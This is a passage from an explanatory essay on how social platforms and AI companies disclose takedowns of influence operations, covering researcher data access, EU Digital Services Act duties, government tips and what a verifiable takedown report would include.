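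François and douek's main concern is what they call a transparency cliff. If a company classifies a network as an influence operation, it publishes a description and perhaps data, but if it classifies the same network as spam, it reports the accounts only as part of a total in the millions. The company chooses the label, and may prefer "spam" to avoid questions or "influence operation" to show that it is vigilant. Facebook promised to report every network it removed under its coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) rule, but nobody outside the company could verify that it did.

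Disclosure can also hurt a company's reputation. Critics asked why Facebook and Twitter hadn't acted against the Turning Point teenagers sooner. Google didn't say whether it had investigated related activity on its services, and it wasn't criticized.

### The end of shared data

The best argument for sharing data is that outsiders have used it to correct mistakes. In February 2019, Twitter said it had wrongly linked 228 accounts to Russia and that it now linked them to Venezuela. A Twitter executive credited an independent researcher with spotting the inconsistency.

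Outsiders could also put alarming numbers in proportion. On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council published their analysis within a week. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 84 percent of them had received no likes, according to DiResta, who worked on research of this kind at Stanford. Readers would react quite differently to hearing about six foreign networks than to hearing about 600,000 tweets that nobody liked, though both describe the same event.

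Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release, and the arrangement soon ended. Republican investigators in Congress and the writers of the Twitter Files portrayed contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship scheme. DiResta was among those accused, so she isn't a neutral witness, but other changes also reduced what outsiders could see. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Meta's replacement is open only to approved researchers.

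The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations before it wound down in 2024. One of its last projects compared platforms and found dozens of accounts still active on X that belonged to networks Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, shows twelve of them posting almost the same complaint about President Biden's tariff policy. Few people saw those posts, but without outside researchers the public might not have known that X had left them up.

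### What EU law requires

The EU has replaced some of this voluntary disclosure with legal duties. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish regular moderation figures, assess each year how people might manipulate their services through fake accounts, and pay for an independent audit. Platforms must also send their reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database, though they don't have to give reasons for decisions about high-volume commercial spam.

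The Act also lets researchers who meet its conditions ask a very large platform for data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request private data, which could include the account-level signals a platform used to identify a cluster. The platform can object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets.

Enforcement began with public data, the easier kind of access. In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which involved terms that barred researchers from collecting public data independently, for example with automated tools. The Commission's case over TikTok's defences against manipulation in the Romanian election was still open almost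 two years after it began.

These rules would help only a little with the data-center accounts. The right to private data covers research on risks in the EU, but the Chinese users were addressing Americans. The right also applies to large platforms and search engines, so a researcher could get X's records more readily than the prompts and work reports on which OpenAI based most of its case. The audits are more promising because auditors can examine internal procedures. But an auditor can confirm that a platform has a sensible process without establishing that it was right about any particular set of 200 accounts.

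### Tips from companies and governments

Much of the evidence behind a takedown comes from outside the company that announces it. When Facebook shared roughly 450 Russian accounts with Twitter in 2017, Twitter found 22 corresponding accounts on its own service. Google has credited leads from the FBI, and Anthropic's Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI. Two announcements about the same network may therefore not be independent findings.

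Government tips are also a problem because officials may want a rival's campaign removed while they run their own. In 2020 Facebook took down a network that targeted audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic and was run by people associated with the French military. Politico then reported that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence of Russian activity in Africa. The tips may have been accurate, but the French officials did not want even-handed enforcement.

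Companies' reports on government requests usually count only formal legal orders, so tips like these don't appear in them. DiResta could give one of the few detailed accounts because congressional investigators released the documents. During the 2020 election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to a research partnership she helped run. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. None of the tips asked anyone to remove a post.

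Without records like those, it's difficult for a user to prove that officials were involved in a removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit over the government's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately linked the harm they suffered to the officials' actions.

The United States has since closed most of the offices that sent such tips:

- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, in the same memo that limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.
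- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave that month.
- The Global Engagement Center lost its authority in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it in April 2025.
- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining work elsewhere.

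Civil liberties advocates had reasonable objections to officials sending platforms secret tips about speech. But the closures ended the government's investigations as well as the tips, and left companies as the main source of evidence. Guthrie asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign campaigns in June 2026, 16 months after it had disbanded its unit on the subject. DiResta noticed that by late August a State Department contractor was advertising for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda.

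### What a checkable report would contain

DiResta's questions about the X announcement are a good start. She asked how much engagement the 200 accounts had received, what the other 199,800 were doing, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a large spam operation. A report that let outsiders test a verdict would include:

- the number of accounts, when they were active, and when the company acted
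- the posts themselves, or a representative sample chosen by someone else
- views and replies, with the operation's own accounts excluded
- the rule that the accounts broke, and the evidence for that
- separate evidence, with a stated level of confidence, for who ran them and who paid
- any tip from another company or a government
- how many accounts turned out to belong to real people, including after appeals
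- the company's own financial interest in the subject

Some secrecy is justified because operators read these reports and would learn what to avoid from a full description of the signals. A public list of names can also harm people who are on it by mistake, as happened to Robert Delaware, whose account Twitter reported to Congress as Russian. Twitter's archive offered a workable compromise by replacing identifying details with codes in the public version and letting approved researchers request the originals. OpenAI could similarly let an outside reviewer read the work reports without publishing the contractor's name.

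Even a full report on every takedown wouldn't show that a company applies its rule evenly, because that also depends on the campaigns it didn't act against. If a developer's publicity firm used ChatGPT to invent 200 residents who wanted a data center, it would break the same rule as the Chinese users did. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its investigators have looked for such a firm. To find out, an independent auditor would need to see which subjects the investigators chose to search and a sample of the clusters they examined and cleared. The auditor could then compare how much evidence the company required before acting against each side of the argument.
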